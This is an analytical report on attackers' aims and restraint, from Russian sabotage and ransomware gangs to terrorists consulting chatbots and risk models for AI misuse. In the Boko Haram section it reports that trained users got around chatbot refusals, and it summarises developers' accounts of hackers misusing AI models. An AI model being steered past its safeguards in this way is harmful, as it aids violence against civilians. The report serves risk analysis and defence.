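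Dragonfly's intelligence chief, Henry Wilkinson, told Newsweek there were "increasing signs of lethal intent or the probability" of a death. Intending a death is different from making one probable. The assassination plot is good evidence of intent to kill one person. The rail explosion suggests at least a willingness to kill whoever was on board. Most of the other incidents are better evidence that the planners accepted a risk of killing people than that they wanted to.

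The low death toll more plausibly reflects fear of retaliation than moral objections, which are unlikely given that Russian forces have killed thousands of civilians in Ukraine. NATO has never said how much sabotage would count as an armed attack and trigger its promise of mutual defence, but a massacre would be the most likely kind to do so. If that fear holds Russia back, Russia is deterred rather than restrained, and better deniability could make it more willing to kill.

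Russia may also not need to kill people for its sabotage to be useful. Kinga Redlowska, a security researcher quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), argues that even failed attacks create fear, use up security resources and test how governments respond. But the campaign has not achieved its larger aim of ending Europe's support for Ukraine. The IISS found no significant reduction in military aid, and European defence spending has grown. Continued failure gives the campaign's planners a reason to try something more violent, and the IISS warns that a mass-casualty attack could divide European governments as well as bring calls for retaliation.

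### Ransomware groups and their rules

Ransomware groups extort money by locking victims' files. Many of these groups lease their software to partners, who choose the victims and share the ransom. Some groups publish rules about whom the partners may attack.

The ransomware group DarkSide announced in 2020 that it would not attack hospitals, schools, charities or governments. It also promised to attack only companies that could afford to pay, so its rules were partly commercial. In May 2021, its software locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. The attack didn't break DarkSide's rules, which didn't protect fuel companies. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets in future.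 About a week after the attack, it said it had lost its servers and was closing because of American pressure.

A group called BlackMatter appeared that July with a longer list of exemptions that included critical infrastructure. American agencies described it as a possible rebranding of DarkSide. By October, the agencies had reported that BlackMatter had attacked several critical infrastructure organizations, including two in food and agriculture.

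Another group, ALPHV, dropped its protection of hospitals more openly. The FBI linked many of the people behind it to DarkSide and BlackMatter. In December 2023, the FBI seized some of ALPHV's websites and gave hundreds of victims a tool to unlock their files. ALPHV's administrator responded by telling partners they could now attack hospitals. In February 2024, American agencies reported that health care had become the most common sector among the group's newly listed victims. That month, an ALPHV partner attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments and prescriptions for much of the American health system, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom.

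These groups had limits, but not the kind that held back the Real IRA after Omagh. The reasons for a limit affect when it is likely to fail:

| Reason for the limit | What more harm would cost the attacker | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Supporters, recruits, votes or sponsors | Supporters who approve of the killing, or an attack that nobody traces |
| Commercial | Ransoms, partners or a reputation for keeping bargains | A victim who will pay more because lives are at risk |
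| Fear of retaliation | Arrest, sanctions or military action | Confidence in staying hidden, or a belief that the enemy has already done its worst |

Commercial motives restrain attackers least when the victims are most vulnerable. A hospital that can't treat its patients has a strong reason to pay quickly, so a gang that cares only about money has a reason to attack it. The main commercial reason not to is fear of retaliation, since such attacks attract the police. ALPHV's change of rules suggests that this fear can stop restraining a gang after the police have acted, because the gang has less to lose.

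Some ransomware groups give up money to follow their own rules. After a partner attacked the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto in December 2022, the group LockBit apologized, gave the hospital a free key to unlock its files and said it had expelled the partner. The apology came almost two weeks after the attack, and by then the hospital had already had to delay some treatment. It is hard to tell whether LockBit was ashamed or afraid of the police.

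### Large losses and unintended deaths

A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how much damage an attacker can do without killing anyone. The company shut down its systems and stopped making cars for about five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers and dealers. That is nearly twice the damage from the Provisional IRA's Manchester bomb, though the two estimates measure different things and are nearly thirty years apart. No deaths were reported, so an assessment that counted only deaths would record no harm from the attack.

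A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters used the messaging service Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack, while its members hid their names. They apparently wanted attention as well as money. The absence of deaths is weak evidence of restraint, because stopping a car factory rarely puts anyone's life in danger.

The same kind of attack is much more dangerous when people's lives depend on the computers. In September 2020, ransomware disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. The ransom note was addressed to the university, not the hospital, and the attackers handed over a decryption key when police told them that patients were in danger. By then, an ambulance had taken a critically ill woman to a hospital in another city, and she died. Prosecutors could not prove that the delay in treatment had killed her.

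The link is clearer in a later case. In June 2024, the ransomware group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital's NHS trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack was one of the contributing factors.

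## What have violent groups and other attackers used AI for?

Most attackers that AI companies report catching want money, secrets or influence. People planning violence have also consulted chatbots, and a terrorist group in Nigeria has set up special units for this purpose. In the publicly known violent cases, the attackers mostly used ordinary weapons such as guns, bombs and vehicles.

### What AI companies report

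Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Those responsible included suspected state-backed hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

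The hacking cases show how much an attacker's aim shapes the attack. A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage operation, used Claude to automate much of its work. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Spies usually want to keep their access, so shutting down a victim's computers would work against their aim.

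Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, worked quickly and more openly. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. In an attack on an energy company, they claimed they could remotely control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes. That access would have been very valuable to an attacker who wanted disruption, but an extortionist would mainly use it as another threat against the company.

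In an earlier extortion campaign, criminals used Anthropic's programming tool against at least 17 organizations, including some in health care and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

Six of the ten case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) are about influence operations, two are about hacking, one is about fraudulent job applicants and one is about a scam. None is about violence. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 it had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

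OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, the operators posed as Americans and complained online that data centres were raising electricity prices. In the other, they criticized US tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no response. Like saboteurs, these operators needed deniability, because the posts would lose their value once readers knew who had written them.

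Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini chatbot, and that those from Iran and China had used it most. Google found that the hackers did familiar tasks faster with Gemini, but it saw little evidence that they gained new abilities.

Violence is rarer in these reports, but The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Anthropic's latest cases include conventional weapons work and biological research. These labels don't show what the users wanted, since a person developing weapons may work for a militia, an army or a company that sells to either.

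### People who acted alone

Nair reports for the website LADbible that Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill one person, Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the attempt with a chatbot beforehand.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had consulted ChatGPT. In notes police later released, he denied that this was a terrorist attack, called it a wake-up call, and wrote that Americans pay attention only to spectacles and violence. This resembles Jenkins's old description of terrorists who want a lot of people watching. But Livelsberger meant the notes for the public, so they may not fully reflect his intentions. The truck was also beside a hotel entrance, so the small number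 of injuries may be partly due to luck.

That May, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Prosecutors said he had consulted an AI chat program beforehand. Bartkus believed that it is wrong to bring people into the world without their consent. He attacked a symbol of birth on a Saturday when the clinic had no patients, even though an ideology that treats life as a harm gives its believers no obvious reason to limit deaths. It isn't clear whether he chose the day to spare people.

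In other cases, the attacks killed several people. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article for Breaking Defense, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst writes that a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a charge sheet in which Indian investigators reportedly accuse the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi of consulting ChatGPT and YouTube. The suspect had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch.

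*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reported a marked rise in plots and attacks that involved AI. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland. But any count depends on what qualifies as AI use. According to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), MEMRI, an organization that monitors extremist media, included the New Orleans attack of 1 January 2025 among three prominent examples. The attacker wore smart glasses with AI features, but he killed 14 people by driving a truck into a crowd.

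People with very different aims now consult AI, much as they use phones and search engines, so an attacker's use of AI is poor evidence of how many deaths he wanted.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from northeast Nigeria, where the Islamist group Boko Haram has fought the government since 2009. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members told her that both factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, get help with weapons and explosives, and review operations afterwards.

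Each faction had a special unit that asked the chatbots questions and passed the answers to commanders. From 2023, foreign operatives trained selected leaders of the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the faction aligned with the Islamic State. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Other jihadists trained the rival faction, known as JAS. Chatbots sometimes refused requests, but former members said trained users could get around the refusals.

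Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access to AI. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains that leaders restricted it to trusted operators to keep oversight. This gives leaders a way to enforce limits on its use, if they want any.

Much of the help the group wanted from AI was for fighting the army. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men on an attack and losing 60. He said that after consulting AI, the group sometimes sent much smaller units. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) describes an ISWAP attack on a military base that failed because the attackers couldn't cross the trenches around it. Commanders reportedly consulted a chatbot, and 18 fighters died practising before attackers crossed the trenches in a second attack.

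Both factions of Boko Haram, ISWAP and JAS, have killed many civilians, so choosing a military target doesn't make the group a restrained attacker. The factions differ in whom they are willing to kill, and when they split in 2016, ISWAP's leaders objected to JAS's attacks on ordinary Muslims. Yet both set up AI units, so willingness to use AI seems to be a poor guide to the limits a group puts on violence.

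Some former Boko Haram members were open to mass-casualty weapons. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some also said the group had considered them in the past. Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", but the former members' accounts are a reason to doubt that it kept to conventional methods on principle. Boko Haram may have lacked the means to make other weapons, or its leaders may have thought that guns and bombs served them well enough.

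The interviews can't settle which. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. They would know about the AI units but not necessarily what the top leaders had considered and rejected. They are also a small and unusual sample of the membership, and they may have exaggerated or played down what they did. Small Wars Journal dates most of Juelich's interviews to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026.

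Juelich didn't measure how much AI helped the group or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, with 384 deaths. But the AI training began in 2023, before both years, so the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

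### Has AI changed terrorism?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in May 2026 that there was only limited evidence that AI was fundamentally changing what terrorists can do. They accept that it makes propaganda cheaper and research on targets quicker, but in the cases they reviewed, terrorists were doing familiar things more efficiently. For attacks, terrorists tend to choose cheap, reliable weapons that are close at hand, such as knives and vehicles. Officials also used to warn about terrorists with cyberweapons, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

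The three researchers also think that preparing for imagined catastrophes takes money and attention away from more likely attacks and can lead governments into bad decisions. For example, fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), Wells wrote that terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt AI. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, said in 2025 that the absence of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticize the assumption that violent extremists quickly master every new technology.

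Juelich's study makes the claim of slow adoption hard to maintain, at least for Boko Haram. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that she told AFP terrorists had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers thought. The claim that AI has not fundamentally changed terrorists' abilities has held up better. Former members described stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, which are serious improvements to things the group could already do.

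Brobst agrees that terrorists will mostly use conventional weapons, but he thinks AI companies should take these weapons about as seriously as CBRN weapons. He argues that they are neglecting the most likely danger by concentrating on CBRN. Guns and explosives already kill thousands of people a year, and many attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics, which better information could help fix. He contrasts the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and the San Bernardino shooting (14 killed) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130 killed). He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics.

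These comparisons probably exaggerate what advice can do. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting, while several teams of gunmen and suicide bombers attacked Paris, and AI doesn't give a group recruits, money, or trust among its members. CSIS also points out that untrained attackers often fail because of stress and inexperience.

The disagreement is more about how much efficiency matters than about what terrorists have done with AI. CSIS expects AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", modestly improving the competence of less capable attackers. But it adds that small improvements matter when a group already carries out many attacks. If ISWAP's attacks in 2025 had been 10% deadlier, they would have killed about 38 more people without using any new kind of weapon. Brobst could therefore be right that AI will get many people killed even if Glazzard and his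 colleagues are right that it has not transformed terrorism.

### Could using AI cost a group its legitimacy?

The sceptics also suggest that terrorists might avoid relying heavily on AI because their supporters may disapprove. Two other researchers, Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace, call this a "legitimacy hazard" and also warn that audiences may come to see AI-generated propaganda, or its producers, as inauthentic. Glazzard and his colleagues find these two risks hard to tell apart, but think both could be serious for jihadists, who value traditional sources of religious authority and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can speak for God.

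This is a reason to be careful about publishing AI-generated sermons. It affects the planning of attacks much less, because supporters can't see a commander asking a chatbot about a broken weapon. One former Boko Haram commander apparently saw no conflict with his faith, and told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Despite the risk, the Islamic State's media operation has used AI-generated newsreaders in its propaganda, according to CREST, a British security research centre.

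Even if supporters did object, they would object to the use of chatbots rather than to the number of deaths, so a group could give up chatbots in response and still kill just as many people.

### The cases nobody sees

Most public evidence of AI misuse comes from people who were caught, died or talked. Developers can describe only the accounts they detect. Police learn what suspects and dead attackers asked AI, and Juelich relied on people who had left Boko Haram. This evidence leaves out attackers who stay anonymous and never talk.

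Even when an AI company catches an attacker, it may see only part of what they did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with older tools and may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what they ask. CSIS found 368,944 text-generating models that could be downloaded from one website, Hugging Face, on 26 May 2026. Attackers therefore have many models to choose from, but the count doesn't measure how often they misuse them. OpenAI has reported that China's covert online operations emphasize Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. It couldn't tell why the two campaigns it exposed in June had used ChatGPT instead, so those campaigns may be unusual.

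The cases missing from developers' reports are unlikely to be a random sample. Fraud and influence operations often run for months and produce a lot of material, which gives a company many chances to notice them. A person planning a single attack may leave much less to find. Attackers who need deniability also have the most to lose from using a service that keeps records. The small number of violent cases in the reports is therefore weak evidence that few violent people use AI, and it can't show what share of them want mass death.

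Most of this past use also involved older or less capable models. The Boko Haram interviews mostly concern models that are now about two years old or more, and Juelich didn't assess whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

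An attacker who never asked a chatbot about mass-casualty weapons in 2024 may not have wanted them or may have assumed the chatbot couldn't help, and the chat history wouldn't show which.

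## How have risk analysts modelled what attackers want?

Evidence about attackers' aims is patchy, so anyone estimating the risk from an AI model has to make assumptions about those aims. Bioterrorism analysts had the same problem two decades ago and developed several ways to include an attacker's aims in a risk model.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The department's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 disease agents by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram of branching possibilities with a probability on each branch, which engineers use to study reactor accidents. The tree had 18 stages, from the terrorists' decision to start an attack to its consequences. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell,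 Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, including how likely terrorists were to choose each target and each agent.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the council objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, so the probability that they would choose an attack didn't depend on what it would achieve. Unlike storms, terrorists can respond to defences. Those who can no longer hijack a plane may decide to bomb one instead.

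An example from Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review, can be used to show how badly fixed probabilities can mislead. A defender with a budget of 3 can buy nothing, a first option that costs 2, or a second that costs 3. The attacker has three possible attacks. The expected damage, in arbitrary units and before any emergency response, is:

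| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First option | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Second option | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose experts put the chance of attack 2 at 60% and each of the others at 20%. Expected damage is then 6.4 with the first option and 7.4 with the second, so the defender buys the first. But an attacker who sees this and wants to do as much damage as possible will switch to attack 1 and cause damage of 10, the same as if the defender had bought nothing.

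Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the review committee, also argued that the event tree made risks look too small. If experts had used it before September 11, they would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of target and weapon, though the terrorists did not assign probabilities to their own choices. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant.

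This argument is weaker than the one about adaptation. An analyst in 2000 did not know which plot the hijackers had chosen, and it is reasonable to give one exact plot a low probability when thousands of others are possible. The analyst can add up the risk from all of them. Some risk analysts still defend event trees for terrorism. Adaptation is a harder problem for them, because a fixed probability stays the same when the defences change.

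The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had corrected the faults in it. DHS replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions.

### Attackers who maximize damage

The National Research Council recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who "seek to maximize the achievement of their objectives". That allows for any objective, including one that more deaths would defeat. The methods it proposed are narrower. One converts the event tree into a decision tree, in which every terrorist choice becomes an "expected-damage maximizing decision node". The model assumes that the terrorist picks the option with the highest expected damage. It keeps the event tree's probabilities for things he can't control, including American countermeasures.

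Gregory Parnell developed the approach further with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, his colleagues at the US Military Academy. In their model, the defender prepares, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) describes their study as a way to capture an intelligent attacker's intent, which the standard analysis may miss. In the National Research Council's version of the decision tree, however, the attacker simply aims to cause the maximum expected damage.

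The committee justified this by citing a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to maximize whatever damage the United States most wanted to avoid. It acknowledged that other terrorists might have different priorities, but said the results would then be better for the defender. That is true only of the harm the model counts. An attacker with other priorities can't kill more people than an equally capable one who is trying to kill as many as possible, but if the model counts only deaths, an attacker who wants to wreck a country's farming could do enormous damage that never appears in the results. The committee partly dealt with this by recommending that DHS add economic, environmental and agricultural losses, while keeping deaths and illness as its main concern.

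The decision tree also leaves out how often terrorists attack, a stage the committee removed because it was one of the two most problematic to estimate. The model therefore compares attacks on the assumption that somebody will carry one out. It does not represent a group that could make a biological weapon but would rather not use it, although that reluctance would lower the chance of an attempt.

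The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. The players have to immerse themselves in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs, so a good team playing the Provisional IRA might well reject an attack that killed too many Catholics. But red teaming mainly reveals vulnerabilities, and doesn't directly show how a government should divide its money between vaccines and detectors.

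### Listing and weighting an attacker's objectives

A value model states what the attacker is trying to achieve before predicting what he will do. Keeney (2007), in *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis*, set out procedures for building one for a terrorist organization as well as for DHS. The analyst first lists the objectives and then represents them with numbers. A common way to do this is to score each possible attack on each objective and add up the scores, giving more weight to the objectives that matter most:

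V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is how well attack a serves objective i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that objective's weight. The weights add up to 1. An invented group that wants attention, needs its supporters and hates its enemy might look like this:

| Objective | Weight | Bombing with a warning | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting attention | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Keeping supporters | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
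| Hurting the enemy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The model predicts that this group will give a warning, even though the group scores the mass-casualty attack higher on two of its three objectives. A value model can represent restraint in this way because it includes the group's other objective, keeping its supporters, which the attack would damage.

Analysts usually build value models by interviewing the people whose decisions they are studying, but they can rarely interview terrorist leaders. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, asked what terrorists want. Siebert and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists’ Objectives Hierarchies*, describe a method that uses leaders' statements and writings, and report its results for al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Hezbollah. The method produces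 a hierarchy of objectives for each group, with narrower aims placed under the broader ones they serve.

The hierarchy is useful because killing can be an end in itself or a means to something else. Al-Zawahiri treated popular support as a means of winning when he told al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq that it was the militants' strongest weapon. In his hierarchy, killing that loses support works against the aims it is meant to serve. For Aum Shinrikyo after 1990, mass death would be close to the top, and no amount of lost support would count against it.

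Leaders' writings are much better evidence of what belongs on the list than of how much weight each item has. In the invented example, the analyst gives supporters a weight of 0.5. If the true weight is below about 0.42, and the difference goes to hurting the enemy, the group will prefer the mass-casualty attack. It is hard to see how anyone could measure a weight that precisely from speeches.

Leaders also write for an audience, and their fighters may have different goals. *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State of Iraq* (Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John, 2016) covers the objectives of the group's followers as well as those of the organization, which helps with the second problem. But many of the attackers AI developers worry about have no organization and may leave no writing to analyze before they attack.

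### Being uncertain about what the attacker wants

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims and represents them with a probability distribution. David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced the method as an alternative to standard game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's preferences and beliefs, or at least that both know the probabilities involved. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide what they know.

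The method starts by imagining the decision from the attacker's side. For each possible attack a, his expected utility is:

Ψ(a) = Σ_d Σ_s U(a, s) × P(s | d, a) × Π(d)

U(a, s) is how much he values outcome s, such as success or failure, after attack a. P(s | d, a) is his estimate of the chance of that outcome against defence d, and Π(d) is how likely he thinks it is that the defender has chosen d. If the defender knew all three, she could work out which attack he would choose. She doesn't, so she treats each of them as uncertain. Her probability for an attack is then the chance that it comes out best for him:

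p(a) = Pr[Ψ(a) is the largest of all his options]

In practice, a computer draws thousands of possible attackers from the distributions, finds each one's best option and counts how often each attack is chosen. The defender uses these frequencies as estimates of how likely each attack is, then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility for herself.

Π(d) is hard to estimate because it depends on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until the defender has no more information to add. For the last step, they use a distribution that assumes as little as possible, then check whether varying it changes the advice to the defender.

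In the main example, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over US territory. It thinks there are two classes of attacker. On a scale where the best result for the attacker is worth 100, the first class values a successful hijacking at between 50 and 100 and not attempting one at between 0 and 50. For the second, less predictable class, both values could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Across 10,000 draws, attackers in the first class chose to attempt a hijacking 84% of the time and those in the second class 39% of the time. DHS thinks an attacker has an 80% chance of belonging to the first class, so the overall chance of an attempt is 75%. DHS's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

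Restraint would enter the model through the value that an attacker puts on not attacking. The attackers' values explain only part of the gap between the two classes, because DHS also assumes that the second class puts the chance of marshals at about 75%, which deters some of those attackers.

Given the defender's utilities in the example, marshals are worthwhile whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31%. Misjudging the mix of the two classes would not change the decision, because the chance would be above that threshold even if the attacker certainly belonged to the second class. Leaving out a class could change it. If 60% of potential attackers belonged to a third class that would never hijack a plane, the chance of an attempt would fall to 30% and marshals would no longer be worthwhile.

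Adversarial risk analysis allows for uncertainty about an attacker's aims, but the analyst has to specify that uncertainty. In another example from the same paper, both sides know that the attacker simply wants the best chance of destroying one of two sites. Rios and Rios Insua, defending the assumption that terrorists are rational, describe rational terrorists as using their limited resources to "cause significant damage" where success is likely. An analyst who drew every possible attacker from that description would get a distribution of maximizing attackers who differ in little except skill and information.

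### Preparing for the worst case

Worst-case methods avoid the question of what the attacker wants. Brown and colleagues assume that he sees the defender's preparations and then does as much damage as he can. The defender chooses the preparations that make this worst outcome as small as possible:

minimum over d, maximum over a, minimum over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

The defender first picks a defence, the attacker then picks the attack that does the most damage against it, and the defender finally picks the emergency response that reduces the damage most. In the earlier table, the worst attack causes damage of 10 under the first defence and 8 under the second, so the defender should choose the second. Emergency measures then reduce the expected damage to 6.5.

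Analysts using this method list the attacks a terrorist could carry out and estimate the damage from each, without needing his letters or a guess about his state of mind. The measure of damage need not be deaths. Brown and colleagues describe a tool for power grids that uses unmet demand for electricity, which suits an attacker who wants disruption. The National Research Council called the model very conservative and added, "But that is what good management does."

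Preparing for the worst case can leave a defender less safe when the attacker isn't maximizing damage. Suppose a restrained attacker would use only attack 2, because the others would kill people he wants to spare. Damage would be 5 with the first option and 8 with the second, and even the best emergency response would only reduce the 8 to 6. A defender who cautiously chose the second option still has her guarantee that damage won't exceed the worst case, but she has spent more money and is less safe against this attacker.

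Whether the second option is a mistake depends on how likely the defender thinks the attacker is to be restrained. Emergency measures aside, the second option leads to damage of 8 against either kind of attacker, since a maximizing one would also choose attack 2. If the probability of restraint is q, the first option leads to expected damage of 5q + 10(1 − q), which is lower than 8 only when q is above 40%. A worst-case analyst doesn't use q, but an adversarial risk analyst has to estimate it. A value model is a way to argue about q from evidence.

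The methods also go wrong differently when the analyst has misunderstood the attacker:

| Method | What the analyst must know about the attacker | What happens if the analyst has the aims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree with fixed probabilities | How likely he is to make each choice | He moves to whatever the defender left open, and the model doesn't respond |
| Value model | His objectives, their weights and how well each attack serves them | A modest error in one weight can predict the wrong attack |
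| Adversarial risk analysis | A range of possible aims and beliefs, with a probability for each | The advice may survive if the true aims are within the range, but can fail badly if they are outside it |
| Worst-case method | Which attacks he could carry out and how much damage each would do | The limit on damage holds, but only for the kinds of damage counted, and the money may buy the wrong defence |

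A government that is unsure what an attacker wants could run more than one of these models. If the worst-case method and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same defence, the government doesn't need to settle the question. Otherwise, it at least knows which belief about the attacker its chosen defence relies on.

### SaferAI's models of AI misuse

SaferAI, a research organization, has applied some of these ideas to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, complain that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk it creates. Their own models multiply four quantities:

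Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

They estimate each quantity first without AI and then with it. For the second set of estimates, they ask experts to imagine a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder. The difference in expected harm is the risk that AI adds.

Each scenario specifies an actor, a target and a vector (the method of attack). For cyberattacks, actors come from a five-level RAND scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Targets come from official lists of critical sectors such as health care and finance. There are 560 combinations, so the researchers select a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks and show different ways AI could help.

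The RAND scale describes skill and resources, much like the taxonomy that Zhang proposed for developers, and none of the three labels specifies what the attacker wants. But the scenarios often imply an aim. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including infrastructure disruption and ransomware, which implies that the attacker wants money. They measured harm in dollars, so a cyberattack that closed factories without killing anyone would count. This is an improvement on assessments that measure only mass death.

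Intent also affects the model's estimates, mainly through the number of attackers and how often each one tries. The researchers separate these two because AI could give more people an incentive to attack and let each attacker work faster. If a group refused to attack hospitals, a hospital scenario would have fewer attackers. But the model doesn't separately estimate how many capable people hold back or why, so experts have to include restraint in a single guess about the number of attackers.

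Those guesses are among the least certain in the model. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects in one of the nine scenarios, discussed their answers and then revised them. They disagreed much more about its effects on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm than about its effect on the probability of success. AI systems imitating experts gave probabilities similar to the humans', but their estimates of the other quantities were often much lower. The researchers also planted three false estimates among twelve probabilities to test whether an expert reviewer would notice them. He objected to all three, but the test covered only probabilities, so it is no evidence that he would have noticed a wrong number of attackers.

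The most capable AI systems at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across them. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risk when rare attacks cause much of the harm, as they do in terrorism, and recommend modelling such attacks separately.

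The models also don't connect the number of attackers to the probability of success. The researchers acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to work. The increase would depend on why they had held back, since better tools remove a technical obstacle but not a political one. Simply raising the number of attackers along with the probability of success would not account for this difference.

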